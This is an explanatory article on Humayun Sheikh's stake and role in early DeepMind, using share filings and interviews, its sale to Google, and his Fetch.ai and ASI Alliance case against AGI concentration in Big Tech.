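# Humayun Sheikh on early DeepMind and the concentration of AGI in Big Tech

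## Who is Humayun Sheikh, and what was DeepMind before Google bought it?

Humayun Sheikh is an entrepreneur who runs Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, that combines artificial intelligence with a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly so that no single party controls it. Before he founded Fetch.ai, he held shares in DeepMind, and conference organisers usually introduce him as a founding investor in it. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. It is now called Google DeepMind and builds the Gemini models. Sheikh argues that artificial general intelligence should not be left to a few large technology firms.

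Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. A chess program is not AGI because it can only play chess. Big Tech means the largest technology companies, chiefly Google (and its parent, Alphabet), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple.

### How DeepMind began

DeepMind had three founders. Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy from North London, had programmed a best-selling computer game in his teens and studied computer science at Cambridge. He then ran a games company called Elixir before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He and Hassabis met at a neuroscience unit of University College London. Mustafa Suleyman, the youngest founder, had left Oxford without a degree and now heads Microsoft's AI division.

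DeepMind's founders aimed to build AGI from the start, when few people would say the word in public. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, introducing a talk on approaches to building AGI and hesitating before he named it. The company's entry in Britain's public register, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, shows that it was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and dropped that name on 15 November. Companies House's list of officers shows that Hassabis replaced the first director, a Cambridge solicitor, on 7 December, and that Suleyman became company secretary the same day.

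DeepMind's founders wanted to write general learning algorithms, which wouldn't need the knowledge of a specific task that engineers normally program in by hand. Its researchers tested this approach on old Atari video games. Their program received the pixels on the screen and had no programmed knowledge of how to play. It tried moves more or less at random, kept what raised its score, and improved over many rounds, a method called reinforcement learning. The same code could then learn another game. In 2013 the company published results in which its system played Pong, Breakout and Enduro better than people did.

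DeepMind was not selling any of this. On its one-page website, the company named simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial applications. It gave no further details, as Andrew Collins remarked in *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (2014).

### Why investors stayed away

In 2010 the field itself had a poor name. Hassabis later told the podcast host Harry Stebbings, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, that almost nobody was working on AI when DeepMind started and that everyone took it for a dead end. The ordinary rules of start-up investing also counted against the company. A venture capital firm raises a fund, buys stakes in young companies and normally has about ten years to turn those stakes back into cash. It therefore looks for a product, or at least for a date by which there will be one. The angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous went through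 DeepMind's case with hindsight and found no product, no revenue and no path to revenue. He admits that he would have declined as well. (He adds that the founder had no experience, which is wrong, since Hassabis had already run Elixir for several years.)

Hassabis raised money for DeepMind from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours while writing *The Infinity Machine* (2026), told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis went to a conference of AI enthusiasts in San Francisco to meet Thiel. In their first conversation he didn't mention his company and talked about chess, which Thiel had played seriously, and the balance between bishop and knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch. By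 Mallaby's account, Thiel got half the company for $2 million, a very low price, which Hassabis accepted because the first AI product was clearly more than a decade off and he had nobody else to turn to.

Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and had to be persuaded to let DeepMind stay in London. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reprints his remarks.

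According to Mallaby, Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was and eventually stopped investing. *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's history on the forum LessWrong, dates Thiel's withdrawal to late 2012 and says that DeepMind had become too expensive for him and too mainstream, because he liked unpopular bets. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, and it does seem odd, given that Hassabis remembers everyone having written off the field two years before.

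### The shares and who held them

Sheikh's claim on DeepMind's history rests on shares. Founders, staff and some early backers usually hold ordinary shares, the basic class of shares in a British company. Investors who put in money later, in funding rounds called Series A, Series B and so on, get preferred shares. These carry rights that ordinary shares lack, commonly including the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company.

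Dilution is the drop in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares to other people. Someone who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it. If the company then sells 100 new shares to an investor, the first holder still has 10 shares but owns only 5%. This need not make the holder poorer, because the new money may raise the value of each share. Since dilution changes percentages over time, a reported percentage means little without a date.

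DeepMind issued shares often. Companies House filings record new issues in December 2010, February 2011 and December 2011, four more in the first three months of 2012, and another four in 2013. The last of these was on 2 December 2013, less than two months before the sale.

Two of these dates fit what is known about the main backers. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, joined the board on 23 February 2011, two days before an issue of shares. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and engineer who helped build Skype, joined on 23 December 2011, five days before another issue. Writers sometimes name Tallinn and Thiel as the two men who funded DeepMind from the beginning. Tallinn objected to this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that he took no part in Series A, that his fund invested in Series B and Series C, and that it ended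 with about 1% of the company. Other backers included Horizons Ventures, which invests the money of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, the entrepreneur Scott Banister, and Elon Musk.

Pulse lists several shareholdings at the time of the sale, taken from an annual return DeepMind filed. The percentages below are based on the return's total of 16,406,358 shares.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company |
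|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk (through a trust) | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

Pulse opens with the claim that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, owned more shares than all three founders. It owned more than each founder individually, but together they had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%, which was more than Founders Fund had, and they may have held options on further shares. If Mallaby's figure is right, the table also shows roughly how Founders Fund's stake was diluted, from one half in 2010 to a little over a quarter by January 2014, though the firm may have bought more shares in between. Sheikh belongs in the table's last row, with Tallinn, Horizons Ventures and the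 remaining holders.

According to the Pulse article, a DeepMind spokesperson said that the founders always held a majority on the board. The register only partly supports this. From February to December 2011, Hassabis was the only founder on a board of three, alongside Nosek and a British investor, David Gammon. Suleyman and Legg became directors in December 2011, which gave the founders three of five seats. When Bart Swanson joined in June 2013, they held three of six. A company can give some directors more votes than others, so the founders may still have held a majority of the votes.

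### The sale to Google

Google took control of DeepMind on 24 January 2014. All six directors left the board that day, and Google's nominees replaced them, including an attorney whose address was Google's headquarters in California. DeepMind had fewer than 100 staff at the time. Its founders sold mainly because their research needed more money and computing power than their investors would supply.

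The news came out on the Sunday. Google confirmed the purchase but declined to give a price, and reporters have disagreed about the figure ever since. The technology site Re/code, which had the story first, put it at $400 million. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) pointed out that Re/code didn't explain where that number came from. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), from the news agency AFP, gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and The Information reported more than half a billion dollars. By the end of that week, Collins had found reports ranging from $400 million to upwards of $600 million. Mallaby gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported the same sum in pounds at the time.

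Published figures range from roughly $400 million to $650 million. The upper end is probably nearer the truth, because Mallaby wrote with Hassabis's cooperation and twelve years after the event, whereas the lowest figure has no stated origin. The figure of 400 million appears in both pounds and dollars, so someone may have mistaken pounds for dollars early on, though this is a guess.

### Sheikh's career and Fetch.ai

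Sheikh came to AI from engineering and trade. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of the crypto industry, has the most complete list of dates. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical, electronics and communications engineering at NED University in Pakistan between 1991 and 1995, and studied business administration at Cambridge in 2003 and 2004. From 2013 to 2017 he was chairman of Mettalis Group, a British commodities trading firm. In August 2014, seven months after Google bought DeepMind, he founded itzMe, a machine learning company, and ran it until the end of 2017. BeInCrypto's *Humayun Sheikh* confirms both posts and adds a third company, uVue, which, according to Zonebourse, sells drone surveillance to farmers.

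Most of Sheikh's published biographies mention DeepMind, but they describe his role differently. CoinDesk's *Humayun Sheikh*, a speaker profile for a 2025 crypto conference, calls him "a founding investor in DeepMind" who supported the commercialisation of early AI technology. London Tech Week's *Humayun Sheikh*, from 2024, has nearly the same sentence but calls him an "early investor", which doesn't necessarily mean he was there when the company was founded. Such profiles usually come from the speaker's own office, so they are weak evidence for either version.

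He founded Fetch.ai in August 2017 with Toby Simpson and Thomas Hain. The company builds software agents, which are programs that act for a person, a business or a machine and deal with one another. For example, one agent might look for a hotel room while another, working for the hotel, offers it. On its site, *Search and Discover*, Fetch.ai now advertises a consumer assistant called ASI:One, which passes requests to such agents. For businesses, it advertises an agent marketplace called Agentverse and "brand agents" that answer customers. Its token, FET, is a cryptocurrency that people can trade on exchanges and use to pay for services, agent registration and transaction fees on the network. Holders can also earn more tokens by locking theirs up to help secure the network.

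Fetch.ai launched its token before most of its products. In February 2019 it sold more than 69 million FET through the crypto exchange Binance for $6 million, or about nine cents each. Binance's chief executive said the sale took 22 seconds. The network went live in January 2020. UKTN's *Cambridge-based Fetch.ai by DeepMind pioneers scores £3.6M for developing decentralised AI*, from March 2021, describes a firm that sold its technology to manufacturers, traders and supply-chain businesses with outdated computer systems. Those customers look rather different from the ones on the company's present website. The £3.6 million in the title came from GDA Group, a digital asset firm in Toronto.

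Sheikh describes most of his work as decentralised AI, the term in UKTN's headline. It means AI that many independent parties build and run using their own computers, data and money, often with a blockchain to coordinate them and handle payment. In 2024 Fetch.ai joined two other decentralised AI projects, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance, which presents itself as an alternative to AI development inside Big Tech. Sheikh is its chairman. When he warns against leaving AGI to a few large firms, he is therefore also selling an alternative, and his company stands to gain if people agree with him.

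## What part did Sheikh play in early DeepMind?

Company filings show that Sheikh owned DeepMind shares by September 2011, when the company was a year old, though his stake was less than 1%. He says he also worked on its commercial side, but there is little evidence for this besides his own interviews, most of them given years later.

### His own account

Sheikh gave his fullest account in *Humayun Sheikh Interview* (24 April 2024), an episode of the Thinking Crypto podcast. He said that he came to Britain from Pakistan as a student, trained as a computer scientist and went into the games industry quite early. (IQ.wiki lists his degree as engineering.) He then met Demis Hassabis, and the two began discussing AGI and working on some of the ideas behind it, which they tested using games. Sheikh later joined DeepMind, where Shane Legg was a colleague. He said that he was "the first investor"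 and was also "looking after the commercialization of AI", and that he left once Google had bought the company.

He gave no dates for his time there. In an earlier interview with the news site Unite.AI, from about 2020 or 2021, he said he had met Hassabis some fifteen years before, which would be around 2005. He also said they had worked together for three to four years on making machines behave more like people. DeepMind was independent for three years and four months, so he may have meant that whole period. DeepMind can't have been his only job throughout, because he became chairman of the commodities firm Mettalis in 2013.

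One technical detail in the podcast can't be right as it stands. Discussing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Sheikh said the technology already existed when Fetch.ai was starting out and that DeepMind had also used it to train agents that learned a game by reading its instructions. He seems to have meant the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, but Google researchers published it in 2017, more than three years after he left DeepMind. He may have been thinking of an older way of handling language, or he may have used another word altogether, since the automatic transcript is garbled at this point. The error doesn't discredit the rest of his story, but it is a reason not to rely on his memory for technical history.

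CNBC interviewed Sheikh in 2023, in an article that Newsio republished. The interview must date from the first week of May, because the article says Hassabis had remarked earlier that week that some form of AGI might be only a few years off, and Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, covered the same remarks on 3 May. Sheikh told CNBC that he had a "lot of respect" for Hassabis, and recalled that one of the first things Hassabis always brought up was how people would control AI and keep it within bounds. It sounds as if Sheikh had heard Hassabis on the subject in person, but this is only weak evidence of a close working relationship, because by 2023 anyone who followed Hassabis's public statements could have said much the same.

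### First, founding or early investor

In the 2024 podcast, Sheikh called himself DeepMind's first investor. The more common labels, "founding investor" and "early investor", come from journalists and publicity.

These terms have no legal definitions, but they mean different things. An early investor is anyone who bought in well before DeepMind became famous. "Founding investor" suggests someone who invested while the company was being set up or very soon after. "First investor" is accurate only if nobody else invested before him.

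Writers have used "founding" and "early" more or less interchangeably. The website Future Sharks called him the founding investor when it retold an older CNBC interview, probably from 2019 or 2020, since the latest DeepMind losses it mentions are for 2018. UKTN called him an early investor in March 2021, and CNBC used both terms in a 2023 article. In 2024 a CoinDesk speaker profile called him an early investor in several technology companies, including DeepMind, and a year later CoinDesk called him a founding investor. That title had already been in use for several years, so the change between the two CoinDesk profiles doesn't show that his publicists had recently upgraded his role.

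The most generous description of Sheikh's role is in FXStreet's *Fetch.ai CEO Humayun Sheikh challenges crypto hype, calls for “substance over memecoins”* (2025), a press release promoting his appearance on a podcast run by the company Quranium. It opens with the question of what a person does after helping to build one of the world's most legendary AI labs, but it adds no facts about what he did at DeepMind.

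### The commercial work

Accounts also differ on how large a role he had. The CoinDesk profiles describe him only as supporting the work, and the programme notes for several podcasts use nearly the same sentence. UKTN wrote that he helped DeepMind commercialise its AI. Sheikh's own phrase, "looking after", makes it sound as if he was in charge.

DeepMind had nothing on sale, so any commercial work Sheikh did must have been mostly planning. UKTN's version could mislead readers into thinking the company already had something to sell.

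His own recollections support this, since he remembers long discussions about revenue and not a business that he ran. According to Future Sharks, he described almost five years of meetings about how DeepMind might earn money and what to do with it. That is longer than DeepMind existed as an independent company. He may have been counting conversations from before its incorporation, or Future Sharks may have got the number wrong. The article is a loose rewrite, and it describes Google's takeover as a purchase of $600 million worth of stocks.

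Hassabis could plausibly have wanted Sheikh's advice. Games were among DeepMind's first planned applications, and Sheikh had worked in that industry. Future Sharks also reports that Sheikh calls himself a good friend of Hassabis, and founders often ask friends for advice. Sheikh never sat on DeepMind's board, but British companies have to register only their directors and secretaries, so the company register wouldn't list him if he had been a commercial manager or an informal adviser.

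### The shareholder list of 2011

The shares are easier to check. Until 2016, British companies filed an annual return that could include a list of shareholders. DeepMind's filing history at Companies House includes a return made up to 23 September 2011, with a full list of shareholders.

That list appears to give Sheikh 43,750 ordinary shares. In the scanned text, each number comes before its holder's name. Reading the name first would credit an employee with Founders Fund's stake. The 43,750 figure also appears in Future Sharks' version of the CNBC interview, so this reading is probably right.

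Future Sharks sets the 43,750 against a total of 3,386,754 shares:

43,750 ÷ 3,386,754 = 1.3%

This must be where CNBC got its statement in 2023 that Sheikh held around 1.3% of DeepMind's shares in 2011. But 3,386,754 is the number of ordinary shares only. DeepMind had already sold preferred shares to investors, and with those the total was 6,383,752:

43,750 ÷ 6,383,752 = 0.7%

The lower figure better measures how much of DeepMind he owned. Preferred shares are also part of a company, and their holders receive part of the price when someone buys it. CNBC's percentage is correct for one class of share, but it is nearly double his stake in the whole company.

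Founders Fund, the main backer, had about 39% of all the shares at that date, more than fifty times as much as Sheikh. Sheikh's holding was close in size to the 35,000 shares, or 0.5%, held by Toby Simpson, who later founded Fetch.ai with him.

### How the stake shrank

DeepMind kept issuing shares, and each issue diluted the holders who didn't buy more. This dilution can be traced through the company's filings. Each share in a British company has a nominal value, a face amount unrelated to its market price. DeepMind's was £0.0001, so dividing the company's share capital by that amount gives the number of shares. At the end of December 2011, for example, the capital was £906.43, so there were 9,064,300 shares.

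The table tracks a fixed holding of 43,750 shares up to the sale. The share counts for the three middle dates come from the capital figures at Companies House, and the final count comes from the annual return that Pulse analysed.

| Date | All DeepMind shares | 43,750 shares as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2011 | 6,383,752 | 0.69% |
| 28 December 2011 | 9,064,300 | 0.48% |
| 2012 | 10,441,200 | 0.42% |
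| 2 December 2013 | 15,506,200 | 0.28% |
| Sale to Google, January 2014 | 16,406,358 | 0.27% |

The total rose by about 900,000 shares between the last two rows. Staff may have turned options into shares shortly before the sale, though that is a guess.

All the percentages after the first are based on the assumption that Sheikh neither bought nor sold shares, though he may have done either. DeepMind's return for September 2013 also has a full list of shareholders, which would show what he held four months before Google took over.

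Founders Fund limited its dilution by buying more shares. Its 39% stake in 2011 amounted to roughly 2.5 million shares, and by the sale it had 4,490,487. Its stake still fell to 27.4%, a drop of less than a third, but a holder who bought nothing would have lost about three-fifths of his percentage over the same period.

If Sheikh kept exactly 43,750 shares, then at the sale he had more than three times as many as Geoffrey Hinton and less than a tenth as many as Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn's fund ended with about 1%, nearly four times Sheikh's stake.

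A small stake could still be worth a lot. Pulse assumed a price of $600 million and calculated that Founders Fund received around $164 million. At that price, 43,750 shares would have brought about $1.6 million if every share earned the same amount. Across the range of reported prices, they would have brought between $1.1 million and just under $1.8 million.

### Whether anyone invested before him

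If Sheikh paid for his shares, the 2011 list shows that he was an early investor in the ordinary sense, because he owned them within a year of the company's incorporation and more than two years before the sale. It is harder to say whether he was the first investor.

Thiel is the other obvious candidate for DeepMind's first investor. In the talk that Pulse reported, Hassabis called him the first "major" investor, which doesn't rule out an earlier, smaller one. Sheikh's ordinary shares are consistent with that possibility, since people who invest before the first formal funding round often receive them. David Gammon, who sat on the board in 2011, may have been another early backer.

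The dates of DeepMind's share issues give a rough test of Sheikh's claim to have been first. The company issued shares in December 2010 and again in February 2011, when Founders Fund got its seat on the board. If Sheikh received his in December, he was probably a shareholder before Founders Fund was. If he received them in February or later, his claim would have to rest on an earlier promise of money. Investors sometimes promise money, or even hand it over, months before a company issues the shares. The annual return doesn't show when he received his shares, because it gives each person's holding on a single day in September.

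The return also does not give the price that any shareholder paid. Sheikh may have bought all 43,750 shares with cash, or he may have received some for his work, as start-ups with little money often pay staff and advisers in shares. If he did receive shares for work, "investor" would describe only part of his role.

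## What lesson does Sheikh draw about who will build AGI?

Sheikh's main lesson from DeepMind is that only three or four companies will be able to afford to train the largest models. He argues that everyone else will have to pool money, data and computers if they want any say over AI.

He connected this to DeepMind's sale in the 2024 interview with Thinking Crypto. He said that when "we" sold to Google, it became clear how expensive it was to train models, and that "without compute you can't really do anything". Compute means processing power, which Google already had in its data centres. He later called large language models "a big boys game" and said he had seen in his DeepMind days how much capital training takes.

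Sheikh stopped short of saying that the cost of compute forced DeepMind to sell, and he didn't complain about what Google did with the company afterwards. His example of the dangers of corporate control was Google's image software.

### The argument in four steps

Sheikh makes his points separately, so the sequence below is a reconstruction. After each step comes what he has said in support of it.

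1. AGI research costs more than independent labs can raise. His remarks on compute support this, although he was talking about language models and not about AGI in particular.
2. Independent labs therefore sell to a few large firms or come to depend on them. Sheikh said that nobody can properly train a foundation model (a large general model that others build on) without backing from a company like Microsoft, Google or Nvidia. He mentioned Inflection, a start-up that had lost most of its staff to Microsoft a month earlier, including its co-founder, DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman.
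3. Control passes with the money. In a short video interview with CoinDesk from about 2024, Sheikh named AI's biggest risk as "non inclusion and corporate control". He told Thinking Crypto that a large company could get AI badly wrong without meaning to. If it made such a mistake with an AGI that went on teaching itself, nobody outside the company could see what had happened.
4. People therefore need another way to pool money, data and computing. Sheikh said he wanted to offer a decentralised alternative for building, testing and deploying AI. The notes for Crypto 101's *The Future of AI and Decentralization* (2024), another podcast he appeared on, describe the ASI Alliance as a way to pool resources and compete with major corporations.

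Sheikh expects the first step of the argument to weaken with time. He told Thinking Crypto that he was describing the situation in 2024, and that better techniques would reduce the computing power and data needed for training.

The third step has the least support. Funders often gain some control over the research they pay for, but how much depends on the terms of the deal, and Sheikh doesn't discuss the terms of DeepMind's. His worry about hidden mistakes is also partly separate from ownership. A large company could let outside inspectors examine its training data, and a decentralised network could contain errors that nobody notices. Sheikh accepts that a company could keep the necessary records on its own systems, but he asks who would then control them.

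In his earlier interview with Unite.AI, Sheikh said that without Google, "companies like DeepMind would have probably failed". This is good support for the first step, because he held shares in DeepMind while it was raising money. If he is right, DeepMind had no realistic alternative to Google's money, and the sale rescued its research.

The sale works as a warning only if another backer could have paid for the research and left the founders in control. The kind of network he now recommends couldn't have done this, because Ethereum, the blockchain that first got him seriously interested in the technology, launched in 2015, a year after the sale.

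### The Yahoo comparison

A year before the Thinking Crypto interview, Sheikh sounded less sure that the leading firms would stay in front. In a May 2023 interview that Newsio republished, he told CNBC that language models were still far from AGI. The industry had made a big jump, he said, but it was aiming for the moon and hadn't reached it. "Google is not born yet, but Yahoo is," he added, comparing the language model companies to an early internet firm.

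Yahoo was one of the most popular sites of the early web, but Google overtook it with a better search engine. If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI and its rivals could lose their 2023 lead, and a company that did not yet exist might build and control AGI.

This is hard to reconcile with the "big boys game" of 2024. A newcomer with a better idea can overtake an established firm if the idea is cheap to try. But if the newcomer must first spend as much on training as Google does, it needs a rich backer, and Sheikh's second step applies to it too. The two views are consistent only if someone finds a much cheaper route to AGI.

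The comparison also does little to ease worries about concentration, because Google displaced Yahoo and then became one of the giants Sheikh warns about.

By 2026 his estimate of how far away AGI was had become out of date. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach. Demis Hassabis had said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Google had come this far without any newcomer displacing it.

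### Building on top of other firms' models

Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that a smallish company had to "sit above" the largest models, and he didn't propose to train a rival to them. He expected language models to become a commodity that large firms would bundle with their cloud computing. The opportunity for everyone else would be in making the models do useful things.

Sheikh's example was a trip from London to Paris. In 2024, a language model could write about Paris, but it couldn't order the cab or check whether the traveller needed a warm coat. He wanted software agents to do those jobs by connecting the model to booking systems, weather services and smaller specialist models. Training the specialist models would still require computing power and data, and he hoped to get both from many independent suppliers.

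He divided the work among the alliance's three founding members. Fetch.ai would supply the agents and the blockchain that recorded their actions. Ocean Protocol would provide ways to share and sell data without giving up control of it, and SingularityNET would research better models. He described superintelligence as a goal "down the line".

So even if this plan worked, a few large companies could still build the first AGI. The alliance might give people more control over their data and the agents they used, but those agents would depend on someone else's models. SingularityNET is the exception, since its head, Ben Goertzel, is trying to reach AGI by a different technical route.

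Asked whether centralised or decentralised AI would prevail, Sheikh said that the future could be a combination of both and that some people would prefer one or the other.

### Merging tokens

The three projects announced the alliance in March 2024 and planned to merge their tokens on 13 June, a date they later moved to 15 July. Holders of OCEAN and of AGIX, SingularityNET's token, could exchange each token for about 0.433 FET. The partners planned to rename FET to ASI and use it as payment for all their services.

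Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that there was "no dilution as such". He supposed that all existing FET was worth $3 billion and that the merger would bring the total to six or seven billion. At $6 billion, a 1% holder's share would fall to 0.5%, as the percentages of DeepMind's early shareholders fell, but it would still be worth $30 million. This is correct only if the incoming tokens are worth what FET's holders give for them.

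The organisations stayed separate. Goertzel and Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol explained the arrangement later that year in The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*. Goertzel credited Sheikh with pushing the merger through. He said a shared token gave the partners a reason to finish joint projects they had discussed for years, while each kept its own management. McConaghy wanted some of the scale that large AI companies have. The combined tokens were then worth about $4.2 billion.

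That figure is much larger than what the alliance could spend on research. A token's total value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, most of which belong to outside holders. If the partners tried to sell a large part of their own tokens to buy processors, the price would probably fall.

### The difficulties he concedes

Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that decentralisation is "a lot tougher to do" because decisions are harder to make and someone has to get systems from different projects to work together. He also called using blockchains to track AI cumbersome and inefficient, and said few people would adopt decentralised AI until it was at least as efficient as centralised AI. He hoped the dedication of crypto's volunteer developers would help close the gap.

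In September 2024 he made a case for decentralised cloud computing, in which many owners rent out their machines through a shared network. He acknowledged problems with coordination, performance and compliance. Performance is especially important for training large models because the processors must constantly exchange results, which machines scattered across the internet do far more slowly than machines in one building. On compliance, he had presented regulation five months earlier as an advantage for the alliance, since officials could inspect its blockchain records at any time. But those records don't determine which country's law applies to data spread over many owners' computers.

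In 2025 he also dismissed the idea of self-organising agent collectives. If agents need an organiser, one still has to be chosen in a decentralised network.

### His interest in FET

Sheikh has a financial interest in this remedy, because FET gains value when people expect the network to grow. In June 2025, a company called Interactive Strength announced a $500 million facility for a FET treasury, a reserve of tokens that a company buys and holds (Hayes, 2026, *Beyond the Token Merger*). Sheikh discussed a FET treasury that August on the CryptoNews Podcast episode *Humayun Sheikh, CEO of Fetch.ai, on AI Agents in Crypto*.

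Sheikh's interest doesn't make him wrong about concentration. Anyone can check the cost of training models independently, and the large firms have a financial interest in the opposite conclusion. His interest is a better reason to check what he and Fetch.ai say about the alliance's success than to doubt his view of concentration.

### Ocean Protocol leaves

In October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation resigned from the alliance and withdrew its directors, effective immediately. The foundation said it needed independent control over its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

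Ocean later gave a fuller explanation, which Hayes summarises. It said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the OCEAN in a community treasury into FET, and that it had refused because the treasury belonged to OceanDAO, which it described as an independent third party. Ocean also called the alliance's governance slow and "administratively heavy", and accused the alliance of caring more about show than products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this account.

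Sheikh accused Ocean of misusing alliance funds and making unauthorised transfers, and offered a $250,000 bounty for information about OceanDAO. Some of the movements of tokens are public. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain records, traced the conversion of 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, as Unchained reported. This matches the merger's exchange rate:

661 million × 0.433 = 286 million

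By 14 October, nearly 270 million of these FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a broker that handles large private trades. Such transfers often come before a sale, but they don't prove that the owner sold every token.

Bubblemaps attributed the conversion to Ocean, which seems to contradict Ocean's claim that it had refused to convert the treasury. According to BeInCrypto, Ocean replied that Ocean Expeditions, a trust established in the Cayman Islands in June 2025, controlled the community's tokens. If the trust converted them, Ocean's claim could be literally true. The dispute would then be about how independent the trust was and what Ocean had promised token holders before the merger.

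Fetch.ai filed a class action in New York over the sale of 263 million FET. Its lawyer, Ed Dartley, said Ocean had led people to believe that 600 million OCEAN were reserved for community rewards. Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied that the suit seemed "designed for consumption on social media", according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. It is unclear what became of the case in 2026.

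Whoever is right about the money, the quarrel exposed a weakness in the alliance's design. The members had merged their tokens but kept separate treasuries and management, and they had no agreed way to decide who controlled the community's share. Sheikh had hoped that shared governance would make decentralised AI easier to run.

### The alliance in late 2026

Fetch.ai and SingularityNET remain in the alliance. According to Hayes, the alliance's planned blockchain, ASI:Chain, was still in developer-only testing in July 2026.

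Fetch.ai has advertised between 2.7 million and 3 million agents. Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha audited its Agentverse marketplace early in 2026 and found just over 36,000 agents active on the network, a little more than 1% of the advertised number. The larger figure appears to include agents that were registered but not active. They also listed 62 missing capabilities, including some in security and agent memory. Fetch.ai still advertises "Millions of agents ready to act" on its home page, *Search and Discover*.

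The network does have users. Hayes reports more than 34 million transactions in 2025. The network has 91 validators, the operators who check and record transactions on its ledger, and about 25,000 people have assigned tokens to them. Control of the ledger is therefore fairly widely spread. But a transaction can be a simple transfer of tokens, so the transaction total doesn't show how much useful work the agents did.

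Sheikh has said of Fetch.ai, "We're creating the same foundation for agents that Google created for websites." Google's position in search is an example of concentration, since websites depend on one company to send them visitors. If Agentverse became the main place to find agents, Fetch.ai could gain similar power over the businesses listed there, even with a decentralised ledger underneath.

The alliance hasn't fully moved to a single token either. FET still trades under its old name, OCEAN has left, and AGIX still had a market price in September 2026. That month a hacker used keys from the alliance's systems to attack Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and a related project, NuNet. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reported that the thief took 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge, a system for moving tokens between blockchains. The thief also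 created hundreds of millions of counterfeit versions of other projects' tokens, including 900 million AGIX, and made about $2.25 million in all.

FET fell only 5%, but the prices of the counterfeited tokens collapsed. Even on a blockchain, someone with the right keys can create tokens or empty a bridge. The analysis firm Bitquery warned after the theft that most of the signing keys had not changed.

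## Does DeepMind's history support the lesson?

DeepMind's history supports part of Sheikh's lesson. The company was in no danger of running out of money when Google bought it, but it couldn't have paid for the research it went on to do, and Google gradually took control of the lab. The lesson fits the industry of 2026 less well. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, don't belong to Big Tech, though both depend on it for money and computing power.

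### Did DeepMind have to sell?

DeepMind's accounts show about £32.0 million in cash at the end of 2013. Its accumulated losses, meaning everything it had lost since it began, grew by about £6.6 million that year. At that rate the cash would have lasted nearly five years:

£32.0 million ÷ £6.6 million a year = 4.8 years

This estimate is rough, because a loss isn't the same as cash spent and a growing company's costs rise. But even if DeepMind's losses had doubled immediately, its money would have lasted more than two years. Sheikh told Unite.AI that companies like DeepMind would probably have failed without Google. If he meant that DeepMind was about to close, the accounts don't support that.

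Much of the cash was new. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site that draws on Hassabis's biography, says that DeepMind raised $25 million in its Series C round in 2013, including $13.6 million from Li Ka-shing's representative, Solina Chau. To Hassabis's disappointment, Peter Thiel had by then refused to invest further, just as AI was becoming popular. So DeepMind could replace Thiel, its main backer, but Hassabis was tired of repeated fundraising and thought it silly to keep proving the company's worth to investors.

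He also had experience bidding against Google. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students auctioned a shell company whose only real asset was the team itself. According to 虎嗅网, DeepMind bid $10 million, nearly everything it had, and Google won with $44 million.

The losses under Google show how much more the later research cost. The 2013 figure below is the growth in accumulated losses.

| Year | DeepMind's loss | How long £32.0 million would have covered it |
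|---|---|---|
| 2013 | £6.6 million | 4.8 years |
| 2016 | £94 million | 4 months |
| 2017 | £302.2 million | 5½ weeks |
| 2018 | £470.2 million | 3½ weeks |

Most of the money went on staff. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* put staff costs at £398 million in 2018, almost four times DeepMind's revenue that year. DeepMind also had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year.

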